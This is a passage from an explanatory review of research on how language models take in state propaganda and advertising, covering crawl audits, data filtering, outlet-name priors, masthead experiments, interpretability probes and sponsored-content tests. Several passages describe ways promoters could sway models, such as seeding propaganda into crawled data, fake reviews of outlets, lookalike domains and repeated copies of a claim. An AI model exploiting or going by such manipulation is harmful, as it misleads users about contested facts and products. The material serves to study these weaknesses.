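Li, Haider and colleagues also tested what happens when a model retrieves state media while answering. They asked four models 720 questions about which claimant each of 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, belonged to. The questions were in the languages of the countries involved. In one condition, the model received articles only from the country whose language the question was in. In another, it received articles from a pool of all the claimants' state media.

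The researchers compared the answers with Wikipedia's. Giving models Wikipedia articles increased agreement in seven of eight cases and left it unchanged in the other. Giving them state media articles lowered agreement in eight of 16 cases, raised it in two and left it unchanged in six. Wikipedia is a questionable standard for judging answers about disputed territory, especially when it is also one of the sources being tested.

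Another measure avoids part of this problem by comparing answers across languages:

bias = (A − B) / B

The bias compares how often the model agrees with Wikipedia when asked in the language of the country that controls the territory with its average rate of agreement in the other claimants' languages. A bias of 100 percent means that the first rate is twice the second. For Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, the bias exceeded 100 percent when the models received only one country's English-language state media, which governments aim at foreign readers. Articles in the country's own language had a smaller effect. The researchers don't know whether the English articles were more slanted or the models gave more weight to English.

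Combining the claimants' media made answers more consistent across languages and reduced the bias in every model, but it also led to the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. All four models are old, and newer ones might handle conflicting sources better.

### What Common Crawl picked up

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, traced particular propaganda operations into Common Crawl. One was the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles with the help of AI. In November 2024, Common Crawl had archived 37 pages from the network's English site, and a year later it had archived about 40,000. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes the pages easy to collect.

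The auditors tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base had learned such material by giving it the first sentence of an article and letting it continue. This large open-weight model lacks the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. It reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article promoting a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The auditors could not usefully test for articles from the Pravda network, because it published most of them after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

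The model reproduced none of the articles that the auditors tried from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta may have filtered out the articles, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms, were empty in the archive because their text loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run that code.

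One of the audit's examples is a press release that China Global Television Network, a state broadcaster, distributed through PR Newswire to publicise a documentary about the Iraq War. The model reproduced the release almost verbatim. It also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from announcements by PR firms linked to Glassbridge. So the model had memorised at least some text from press releases, including one sent through a wire service. The audit did not test whether the model treated the releases' claims as true, and there are too few examples to estimate how common such memorisation is.

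### Filtering propaganda out

Some developers remove this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the Latvian company Tilde's 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. The developers first removed websites on public and custom blacklists, including the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions. They consider excluding the sanctioned sites a legal duty.

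The remaining Russian text still contained a lot of propaganda, so they used software to sort it into 200 topics. They then removed the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5 percent of the Russian documents. They argue that because public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, what remains online in Russian is likely to be one-sided however many people wrote it. They also cite the Pravda network's output of more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 and a NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

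A topic filter can't distinguish a Kremlin article about the war from an exiled journalist's report on it. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forum discussions. They lacked the resources to train a second model without the filter and have not tested the finished model for political bias, so nobody knows how much the filter helped. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda.

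A developer could easily blacklist the press-release wires to reduce promotional content, but this would also discard reliable details such as prices and release dates, and would miss sponsored features on newspaper sites. Filtering by topic would remove far more useful information, because a model trained on no text about mattresses would know nothing about them. Removing all the promotion a developer can find also removes examples from which a model might learn to recognise the rest.

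### How far the comparison applies to advertising

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence a model most when it produces a large amount of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and is used mostly in one country. They think this applies beyond governments. In a smaller study of 41 vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health agencies also influence models, so an institution does not need to control the press to have an effect.

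Most advertisers meet these conditions less well than the Chinese state. No company accounts for anything close to 24 percent of the pages about phones or cars. A phone maker's press releases compete with contradictory ones from its rivals and with many independent reviews, and the company can't ban criticism. For well-known products, any one sponsor's influence should therefore be weaker than what the studies found for Chinese state media.

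Advertisers in the same industry agree on some things, though. Mattress companies dispute whose mattress is best, but they all gain if people believe they should replace their mattresses often. A claim that suits a whole industry could appear in thousands of articles from different sponsors, with no competitor paying for the opposite view. That would be closer to state media, even without central coordination.

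Like state media, a seller's text about an obscure product may also have little competition. WorldStateMedia shows that coverage can be very one-sided even without censorship. Li, Haider and colleagues took about 216,000 English articles from Russian-controlled outlets and about 4,000 from Ukrainian-controlled ones, and grouped the facts in them into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 of these topics contained facts from the Russian side only. A model trained only on these articles would have nothing to compare Russia's version with on those topics.

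A small company publishes much less than a state, though. Suppose a company wrote or paid for 36 of the 40 pages about its new mattress. Its 90 percent share is far higher than the Chinese state's share of any political topic in CulturaX. But 36 pages is far fewer than the 6,400 articles in the Llama 2 experiment, so the model may learn little about the mattress from them. To answer a user's question about it, the model would then have to search the web, where nine in ten of the pages it could find would come from the seller.

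The Chinese studies also can't show whether models recognise a source with a stake in the story and discount what it says, because none of them varied the information a model had about who wrote an article. A model that answers more favourably in Chinese may only be predicting what Chinese text usually says, without treating the state's claims as true.

Researchers could adapt the two-language method to advertising by finding brands that advertise heavily in one language and hardly at all in another. If a company had paid for hundreds of articles in German but none in French, they could compare a model's answers about its products in the two languages. The products would need to have similar ratings from independent reviewers in both countries, since a company may advertise most where its products are already popular.

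## Tests of how far an outlet's name sways a model

Some researchers have kept a text the same and changed only the outlet named as its source. If the model's answer changes with the name, the model has a source prior, meaning it gives the source some credibility before considering the text. A sponsored article usually appears under the name of the newspaper that sold the space, so a strong prior could make the model more likely to believe the advertiser's claims.

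### Asking models to rate news sites

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked language models directly to rate the credibility of news sites. The current version of their study covers nine OpenAI, Google and Meta models from 2024. Each model saw the web addresses of 7,523 sites, one at a time and without any articles, and was told to score each site from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it knew nothing about the site.

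On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.50 with human experts' ratings and 0.79 with one another. GPT-3.5, an older model, also had a correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ratings, so there was no clear sign that newer models did better. Relative to the experts' ratings, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning US outlets higher than right-leaning ones.

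Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet from their training data. This would explain why models from rival companies agree with each other more than with the experts. If they are right, promoters could try to influence models by publishing fake reviews of news sites for them to learn from.

Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models misidentified aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, as the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is aldf.org. These results don't show whether a model's rating of a site affects its answers to other questions.

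### Conflicting facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested that with 13 open-weight models and 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. Each pair consisted of two tables about the same fictional person, product or other entity, identical except for one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers asked about that detail and gave the model two possible answers, A and B. They first showed the tables without sources, then attributed each table to a different source. The preference for A's source is the change in the probability of answer A:

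SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55 percent when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70 percent when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first figure removes any preference the model already had for A. The researchers also showed each pair of tables in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

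Government agencies ranked first overall and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Eleven models produced the same ranking even when they could answer "Can't be answered", so it wasn't just a result of forcing a choice.

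Schuster and colleagues made up the newspapers' names by combining common patterns, such as "The ... Herald", with fictional places, so the papers had no track record that the models could have learned. Most models slightly preferred a paper from the same place as the entity in question. This supports the earlier suggestion that a content farm could benefit from a name like a local newspaper's. The study included no companies, so it doesn't show where a press release under a company's own name would rank.

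### Repetition by weaker sources

The ranking was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency, the most trusted kind of source, against social media users, the least trusted, and gave the users extra support in three ways.

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the same table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
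| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. In the third, they stayed with the government.

Showing the table again swayed the models about five times as much as naming a second supporter did, which is nearly the opposite of what the earlier calculations about copied articles would justify. A press release that appears in several search results would have the same advantage, even if none of the sites had checked it.

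Instructing the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then tried further training on Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to match the teacher's answers:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

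D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. In both terms, the teacher's input contains each table only once. The first term preserves the student's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.6 points, when the model chose between a government source and a table with no source. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government. The training examples had used only newspapers and private individuals, so the effect extended to kinds of source not used in training. But the repeated tables were exact copies, which ordinary deduplication would also remove. Nobody has tested the method on reworded press releases.

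### Real outlets and shops

When a test uses real outlet names, the model's choices also reflect what it has learned about those outlets. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models two differently worded versions of the same news story under the names of different outlets and asked them to pick the one with the higher journalistic standards. The researchers varied the outlets and their order to work out how often each model picked each outlet. They also ran similar tests with academic journals and online shops.

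The larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with each other. Many of the preferences were sensible. Models chose papers attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine 96 percent of the time when the subject was medicine, but only 19 percent when it was computer vision.

The researchers also asked the models directly which sources they preferred, and how well the answers matched the models' choices varied widely by model and set of sources. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, seemed to favour news accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing between stories. Schuster and colleagues made a similar comparison in 195 combinations of model and source types. Asking directly produced a stronger preference in the same direction as the model's behaviour in 139 of them, and the opposite preference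 in 38. A chatbot's claim that it would trust a newspaper more than a sponsor is therefore weak evidence of what it will do.

Khan and colleagues next used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that groups coverage from the left, centre and right. Each model chose one of three articles. Hiding or swapping the outlets' names substantially changed the choices. The models still selected right-leaning articles when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Someone who saw only the original choices might have attributed the whole pattern to a bias against right-leaning content.

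These models are fairly small and no longer recent, but newer ones behave similarly when choosing among search results. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The study examined pairs of results where one met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the worse result came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the typical model selected the worse one 68 percent of the time. When the better result came from the favoured site and the worse one from the avoided site, it selected the worse one 2 percent of the time.

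Differences between the results themselves could explain part of that gap, so the researchers also swapped the site names on pairs of equally suitable results. The same product became 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to be chosen when it carried the favoured site's name. The effect was smaller for papers and hotels. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that AI research agents adopted misleading material more often when it came from high-authority sources. Presenting the material as an academic paper rather than a post made a bigger difference.

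### Lookalike names

A model that connects "NYT", "nytimes.com" and "The New York Times" can apply the same prior to all three. Khan and colleagues found that many models do this well when the names look alike, but less well when they don't. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time when shown its full name, but 53 percent of the time when shown its X handle, @apfactcheck.

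The researchers warn that impostors could exploit this reliance on resemblance. They didn't test this with an imitation site, but the confusion over aldf.com shows that a similar address can be enough to mislead a model about who runs a site. For a promoter, imitating a newspaper's site would be cheaper than paying the real newspaper, but it would be illegal in many places and the imitation might not rank well in search.

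### How training could produce the preference

Models may absorb an outlet's reputation from what people write about it. Khan and colleagues tested this crudely by counting how often outlets' names appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training corpora. The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News ranked low despite appearing more often than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high. Such counts can't distinguish praise from criticism, so they don't rule out a subtler link.

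Later training also affects which outlets a model prefers. Two of the 12 models started from the same version of Llama, but different further training gave them markedly different preferences.

Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops, with names such as Kelto and Varnis, to test whether training could make a model prefer one shop over the other. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, rewarding the choice of the product that better met the user's request. In one version, the better product carried a particular shop's name 80 percent of the time. When these models then chose between two equally good products, they picked that shop's product 70 to 75 percent of the time. The figure stayed near 50 percent when the better product in training had been equally likely to come from either shop.

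The reward never depended on the shop's name, but the name was a useful shortcut. Something similar could happen with news if developers reward accurate answers and those answers usually draw on well-known newspapers. The model would learn to rely on a newspaper's name, and that training wouldn't teach it to make an exception for the paper's sponsored features unless the examples included some.

### The same article under eight mastheads

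Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied vision-language models, which can read pictures as well as text. This is a useful case because a picture of a page still contains the masthead and layout that text extraction removes. The researchers made images of six neutral articles, on subjects such as a reservoir and a telescope, and put the names of eight real outlets on them. They asked the model, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and compared the scores it gave to the answers "Yes" and "No":

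credibility = score for "Yes" − score for "No"

The result is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No", so zero means the two answers are equally likely. The table shows results for the paper's main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, alongside Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, where lower numbers mean more factual reporting.

| Outlet | Model's credibility score | Professional rating |
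|---|---|---|
| New York Times | +6.32 | 1.4 |
| Reuters | +5.80 | 0.0 |
| The Guardian | +4.42 | 1.8 |
| BBC | +3.91 | 2.1 |
| Daily Mail | +1.48 | 7.1 |
| Daily Mirror | +1.06 | 6.0 |
| The Sun | −0.66 | 5.0 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | 8.0 |

The scores span nearly 11 points in log-odds. The model was about 99.8 percent likely to say yes to the New York Times and about 1 percent likely to say yes to the National Enquirer. The first four outlets had a broadsheet layout and the other four a tabloid one, but layout explains little of the range, because the two layouts scored only about 1 point apart without a masthead. The wording of the question mattered more than layout. Four alternative wordings produced ranges of 3.3 to 4.6 points, so the 11-point range shouldn't be treated as a general measure of how much mastheads matter.

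Qwen's ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the professional ratings, but there were only eight outlets, in two very different groups. A model that could tell the groups apart but ordered the outlets within each at random would still average 0.76. Qwen ranked the Daily Mail, the Daily Mirror and the Sun in the reverse of the professional order.

The researchers then made two versions of each article, both with the same facts. One cited named sources and public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational language.

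| | Well-sourced article | Article with warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted outlets | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Distrusted outlets | −1.00 | −4.21 |

A poorly sourced article from a trusted outlet scored higher than a well-sourced one from a distrusted outlet. In a statistical model of these scores, the outlet had 1.79 times as much influence as the quality of the evidence. A web address alone could also outweigh the evidence, but a famous journalist's byline or an expert quoted in the text could not. Five of the seven language models tested gave the outlet's name more weight than the evidence.

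Liao and Cao conclude that models defer to the outlet even though they can judge the article. As evidence, they asked Qwen whether the article cited specific sources, and its answers depended almost entirely on the text. But their main question was about the news source, and a sensible person might also rely on the outlet's name when asked whether the New York Times is a credible source. To show that the name makes a model believe a weak article, researchers would need to ask whether the article's claims are true. Schuster and colleagues did ask about facts, but they used invented sources and bare tables.

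### Where in the network the judgment forms

A language model processes its input in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Liao and Cao used three methods to find which of Qwen's 28 layers turn the outlet's name into a judgment about credibility.

The first test was probing, the method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to look for source tags in a model's internal activity. One probe sorted the outlets into trusted and distrusted perfectly at every layer, including the first. This result was uninformative, since a probe can succeed just by recognising the names. The researchers therefore had a second probe predict the exact credibility scores of outlets it had not seen in training. It was most accurate at layer 19, where it explained 79 percent of the variation in scores.

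A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run of the model into another. The researchers ran the same article under the Daily Mail's masthead and the National Enquirer's. They copied the activations of one layer from the first run into the second and measured how far the Enquirer's score moved towards the Mail's:

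transfer = (score after copying − Enquirer's score) / (Mail's score − Enquirer's score)

A transfer of 0 means copying changed nothing, and 1 means the Enquirer's page scored as if it came from the Mail. Transfer was 0.05 at layer 18, 0.37 at layer 19 and 0.85 at layer 21. InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, changed at about the same relative depth. The researchers copied activations only at the last position in the input, where the model is about to answer, so the judgment could have formed in an earlier layer at another position, such as the masthead, and reached the last position only at layer 19.

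The third method, steering, changes the model's activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler components, and found one component that was active for the Enquirer, the Sun and the Mirror. Adding it while the model read pages from trusted outlets cut the gap between trusted and distrusted outlets by 41 percent, and the model kept 75 percent of its sensitivity to the evidence. Scores for poorly sourced articles from trusted outlets fell from +1.58 to −0.76. The component also worked, though less strongly, on outlets the researchers had not used to find it.

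Patching also showed that the outlet's name and the evidence act through the same layers to about the same degree. The name seems to have more influence because it sends a larger signal. Better evidence raises the score by about the same amount whichever outlet is named. This method reduces the effect of outlets' names in general, so it can't separate a newspaper's sponsored features from its reporting. Nobody appears to have looked for a component that responds to sponsorship.

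### Telling a model to ignore the outlet

Instructions would be a much simpler remedy, but the evidence is mixed on whether they work. In the AllSides test, when Khan and colleagues told the models not to favour any particular news source, the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets fell little and sometimes grew. Liao and Cao told Qwen to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore who had published it, which cut the gap between trusted and distrusted outlets by 89 percent, more than twice the reduction from steering.

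The models and tasks differed, but the wording of the instructions may also have mattered. The first instruction included only something to avoid, while the second included what to use instead. Two results from shopping tests fit this explanation. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest seller 70 percent of the time, up from 48 percent. When Song and colleagues told models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices, the models' choices hardly changed. Telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap reduced their preference for the other shop by 7 to 23 percentage points.

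If the explanation is right, a developer worried about sponsored articles should give the model a specific instruction, such as to check whether anyone other than the seller supports a claim. A general warning against bias would probably be less effective. None of these studies tested such a specific instruction on paid content.

### A sponsored article under a trusted name

Advertisers can buy space in trusted outlets. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2026) found advertorials on one in three news websites, including those of CNN and the Guardian. In the masthead experiment, the Guardian's name scored +4.42, compared with +0.41 for a broadsheet page with no masthead. A model that didn't detect the sponsorship would presumably give a paid article in the Guardian the same advantage of about 4 points as the newspaper's own reporting.

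On the same measure, moving a weak article from a distrusted outlet to a trusted one raised its score by 5.8 points, while improving its sourcing at the distrusted outlet raised it by 3.2. But an advertiser usually starts from the company's own website, and none of these experiments measured how much credibility models give to company websites. The gain from moving a press release onto a newspaper's site could therefore be larger or smaller than 5.8 points.

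The effect of an outlet's name could also shrink if the input included a disclosure label that influenced the model's judgment. No published study appears to have varied a "sponsored" label on a news article while keeping the outlet's name the same. Researchers have added such labels to product listings, but those listings have no newspaper's reputation that could offset the label.

In one test, Liao and Cao labeled pages with a source that contradicted their layout, such as a disreputable source on a page that looked like a broadsheet. The broadsheet layout prevailed over the label in all six cases, while tabloid and social media layouts prevailed in only two of 12. This is fairly close to testing a newspaper's design against the words "Paid post", but the label named a source and didn't indicate that anybody had paid, so the result may not carry over. Six cases are also very few, and layout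 had little influence on Qwen elsewhere in the study.

A finance study suggests that document length may also matter. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) removed real disclosures from 20 companies' filings and asked a model for an investment judgment. Removing a clearly adverse disclosure had a small effect when the model saw only an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens. It had no effect when the model saw the complete filing, even though the model could find the disclosure in all 20 filings when told to look for it. Similarly, a model might be able to find a two-word label among several long search results when asked, without the label affecting its answer.

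The missing experiment would need no new training. Researchers could show a model the same article under the New York Times masthead with the label "Paid post", with a harmless label such as "Long read", and with no label, then repeat all three under an invented masthead. Each time, they would ask the model whether particular claims in the article are true. If "Paid post" lowered belief in the sponsor's claims more than "Long read" did, the model would be using the disclosure. If the "Paid post" label lowered belief less under the New York Times masthead than under the invented one, the newspaper's reputation would be weakening the effect of the disclosure.

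### The cost of removing the prior

Outlets' names carry real information, which models would lose if developers trained them to ignore those names, though doing so could avoid lending newspapers' credibility to their advertisers. Liao and Cao consider most of the models' prior about outlets warranted and don't propose removing it. They are concerned about specific errors, such as the Daily Mail's high score. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether source preferences are desirable, but note that they could help users find high-quality sources. People rely on source cues too, and according to *Label Over Logic?* (2026), such cues bias people's judgments of fallacies more than language models' judgments.

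None of these studies measured how much accuracy a model would lose without the prior, but an example gives a rough idea. The newspaper described earlier is right 90 percent of the time in its reporting and 50 percent of the time on contested claims in its sponsored features, which make up 5 percent of its articles. Suppose it disagrees on a yes-or-no question with a little-known site that is right 70 percent of the time, and that the two make mistakes independently.

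| How the model decides | Correct when the two disagree |
|---|---|
| Ignores the names and picks at random | 50% |
| Always sides with the newspaper | 76% |
| Sides with the newspaper except in sponsored features | 79% |

Most of the benefit comes from knowing the newspaper's record. Recognising sponsored features adds only 3 percentage points to overall accuracy because they are rare, so a test of average accuracy could easily miss it. But when a disagreement involves a sponsored feature, a model that always sides with the newspaper is right 30 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one that recognises the sponsorship.

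## Tests of whether models discount commercial motives

A reader who knows that a seller paid for an article has a reason to doubt it, whichever outlet published it. Researchers have run three kinds of experiment to test whether language models take such motives into account. In some, they told the model what the speaker stood to gain. In others, they put a "Sponsored" tag on an item. In the rest, the model had to infer that somebody had an interest in the claim, as it would with a sponsored article that had lost its label. Models did well in simple tests when they were told the motive, and they slightly penalised tagged items. They did much worse when they had to infer the motive. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, because no published study appears to have put the same text through all three conditions.

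### When the model knows the motive

A vigilant reader should treat advice differently from information that nobody meant to pass on. Wu and colleagues tested this with a guessing game from psychology. Two players estimate the difference between the number of blue and yellow circles in a picture. Player 1 gets easy pictures, and Player 2 gets hard ones with the same answers. After a first guess, Player 2 sees a number from Player 1 and may revise the guess. The number is either advice, which Player 1 could have made up, or Player 1's real answer, which Player 2 has secretly seen. The players win together in some versions and compete in others, and competing gives Player 1 a reason to mislead.

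GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. Like people, both models moved less towards advice than towards an answer they had secretly seen, and they moved further when the players' rewards were aligned. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they moved further towards the other player's number in every condition. In three of four cases they moved more than 60 percent of the way, compared with about 35 percent for people.

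A second experiment used the recommendations described earlier, in which a stranger, neighbour, friend or romantic partner stands to gain between $0 and $1,000. Ten language models rated the recommended option after each speaker's recommendation. In separate conversations, they rated how much they trusted each speaker and how attractive each incentive was. Wu and colleagues put these ratings into the rational model of vigilance to calculate how much each recommendation should have influenced the language model, and compared this with how much it did. They also compared the language models' answers with people's.

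| Model | Kind | Correlation with rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Large | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Large | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Large | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Large | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small | 0.61 | 0.70 |
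| Llama 3.2 3B | Small | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Small | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The correlations with the rational model measure consistency. A language model that considers a speaker selfish should give that speaker's recommendation less weight, and the large models did this reliably. But the correlations would be the same if a model rated every product two points too high, so they can't show whether the models trusted the speakers too much or too little overall.

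The reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, did worse than the other large models. DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself and −0.14 when it advised a user who had received it. In the second role, it effectively ignored who the speaker was and what they would earn. Wu and colleagues don't know why. They ran the reasoning models only 10 times per condition because of the cost, compared with at least 40 times for the others.

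The set-up made the motive very hard to miss. Unlike people reading advertising, each model rated all 16 combinations of speaker and incentive in a single conversation, so it saw the same recommendation repeatedly with only the speaker and the payment changed.

All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the three reasoning models were among the first of their kind, so the table is a poor guide to current systems. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested a related skill in 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and found that newer and larger ones were no better at giving more weight to more reliable news sites.

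### When a label marks the advert

Online shops provide the best evidence on labels, because researchers can assign the labels at random. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. An AI agent looked at a screenshot of the page and bought one product for a shopper with no particular requirements. The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, such as staplers and toothpaste, shuffling the positions and varying the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly assigned tags, including "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

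They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score *U* and the agent's probability of buying product *j* is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

The sum runs over all eight products. Price, rating, position and tags each raise or lower a product's score. A tag that adds *b* to the score multiplies the odds that the agent buys the product by exp(*b*). For the "Sponsored" tag, *b* was −0.14 with Claude Sonnet 4, −0.25 with GPT-4.1 and −0.26 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

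The table shows the effect on a product that would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of being selected. The last two rows follow from the study's estimates.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from bottom row to top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Move to top row and add "Sponsored" | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

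Because the tags were assigned at random, the drop in the first row comes from the word "Sponsored" and not from worse products. Raising the price by 9 to 17 percent would have about the same effect. But sponsorship usually buys a better position as well as a tag. Even with the tag, an advertiser who moved from the bottom row to the top would sell about two and a half times as much with Claude Sonnet 4 and about twice as much with GPT-4.1.

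It is hard to say whether the penalty is the right size. In this experiment the tag carried no information about the product, so a shopper who knew how the researchers had assigned it would have ignored it. In a real shop, sponsored products could be better or worse than average. The response to "Overall Pick" is more worrying, because the agents treated the shop's endorsement as strong evidence even though a shop also profits from what it recommends.

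The tags had the same effects when the agent received a plain text list instead of a picture, which suggests that a label could also work in the text of a web page if it survived extraction. A shop listing is a much easier case than a news article, because the tag is one of a few facts about each product and appears beside the price, while "Paid post" is two words above several hundred. The experiment also measured what the agents bought, not which claims they believed. All three models are from 2025, and the behaviour can change quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row.

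### When nobody states the motive

In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, for products ranging from a VPN service to nutritional supplements, and removed the brand names so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the brands. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B received the transcripts along with each video's title, channel name and description. In separate conversations, each model rated the product, the trustworthiness of the channel, and how much the channel gained from the deal.

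The researchers again used the other two ratings to calculate what the product ratings should have been. The correlations between the calculated and actual ratings ranged from −0.01 to 0.19 across 12 combinations of model and prompt, compared with about 0.8 to 0.9 for the same models in the simple scenarios.

The researchers next added a sentence telling the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to the channel's intentions and incentives. All 12 correlations rose, and eight of the increases were statistically significant, but the highest correlation was only 0.31. Other instructions, such as a warning about bias, helped less.

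Long transcripts may be part of the problem. When GPT-4o answered directly as the buyer, with the added sentence, its correlation was 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero on the longest quarter. The correlation was higher for the shorter transcripts in 10 of 12 such comparisons, and in the other two both correlations were zero to 15 decimal places. Real data would hardly ever produce an exact zero, so the rational model may have made the same prediction for every video in those groups.

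A low correlation doesn't show that the adverts influenced the models, because a model that gave every product the same sceptical score would also have a correlation of about zero. Even a careful reader might not get close to 1, because a transcript contains information about the product that the rational model leaves out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the language models may have used this information, and they had no human ratings for comparison. The experiment does show that how the models rated a product had little to do with how they rated whoever was selling it. Sponsored news is probably harder still to judge, because it may not mention the sponsor as a YouTube presenter usually does.

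Readers also have to infer the commercial motive behind product descriptions. Sellers rarely state in a listing that they wrote it, though any experienced shopper knows they did. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much one sentence in a description is worth to the seller. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them.

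With prices equal, GPT-4o chose headphones described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers in all 144 trials. Several other sentences also won nearly every time, so these results couldn't show which was strongest. The researchers therefore raised the price of the product with the added sentence in steps, up to 26 percent, until the model chose it only half the time:

price-equivalent = smallest *g* for which S(g) ≤ 1/2

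*g* is the extra price as a percentage, and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model still chose the more expensive product. If the share were 60 percent at an extra price of 12 percent and 40 percent at 18 percent, the price-equivalent would be 15 percent. Each product appeared first in half of the trials and came with the sentence in half of the trials.

For GPT-4o, the best-seller claim was worth 12.9 percent of the price, or about $17 on $130 headphones. It therefore helped the seller about as much as an 11 percent price cut, without giving the buyer a discount. Results for three of the models show how much the effect varied.

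| Sentence added to the headphones | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |

A low figure can mean that a model treats the claim as unreliable or that it gives price a lot of weight. Buecheler and colleagues think the second explanation fits Claude Sonnet's response to the expert recommendation, because the model still favoured the recommended headphones when prices were equal. The percentages are also imprecise, because they come from six pairs of headphones and rewording the task changed some results by about 8 points.

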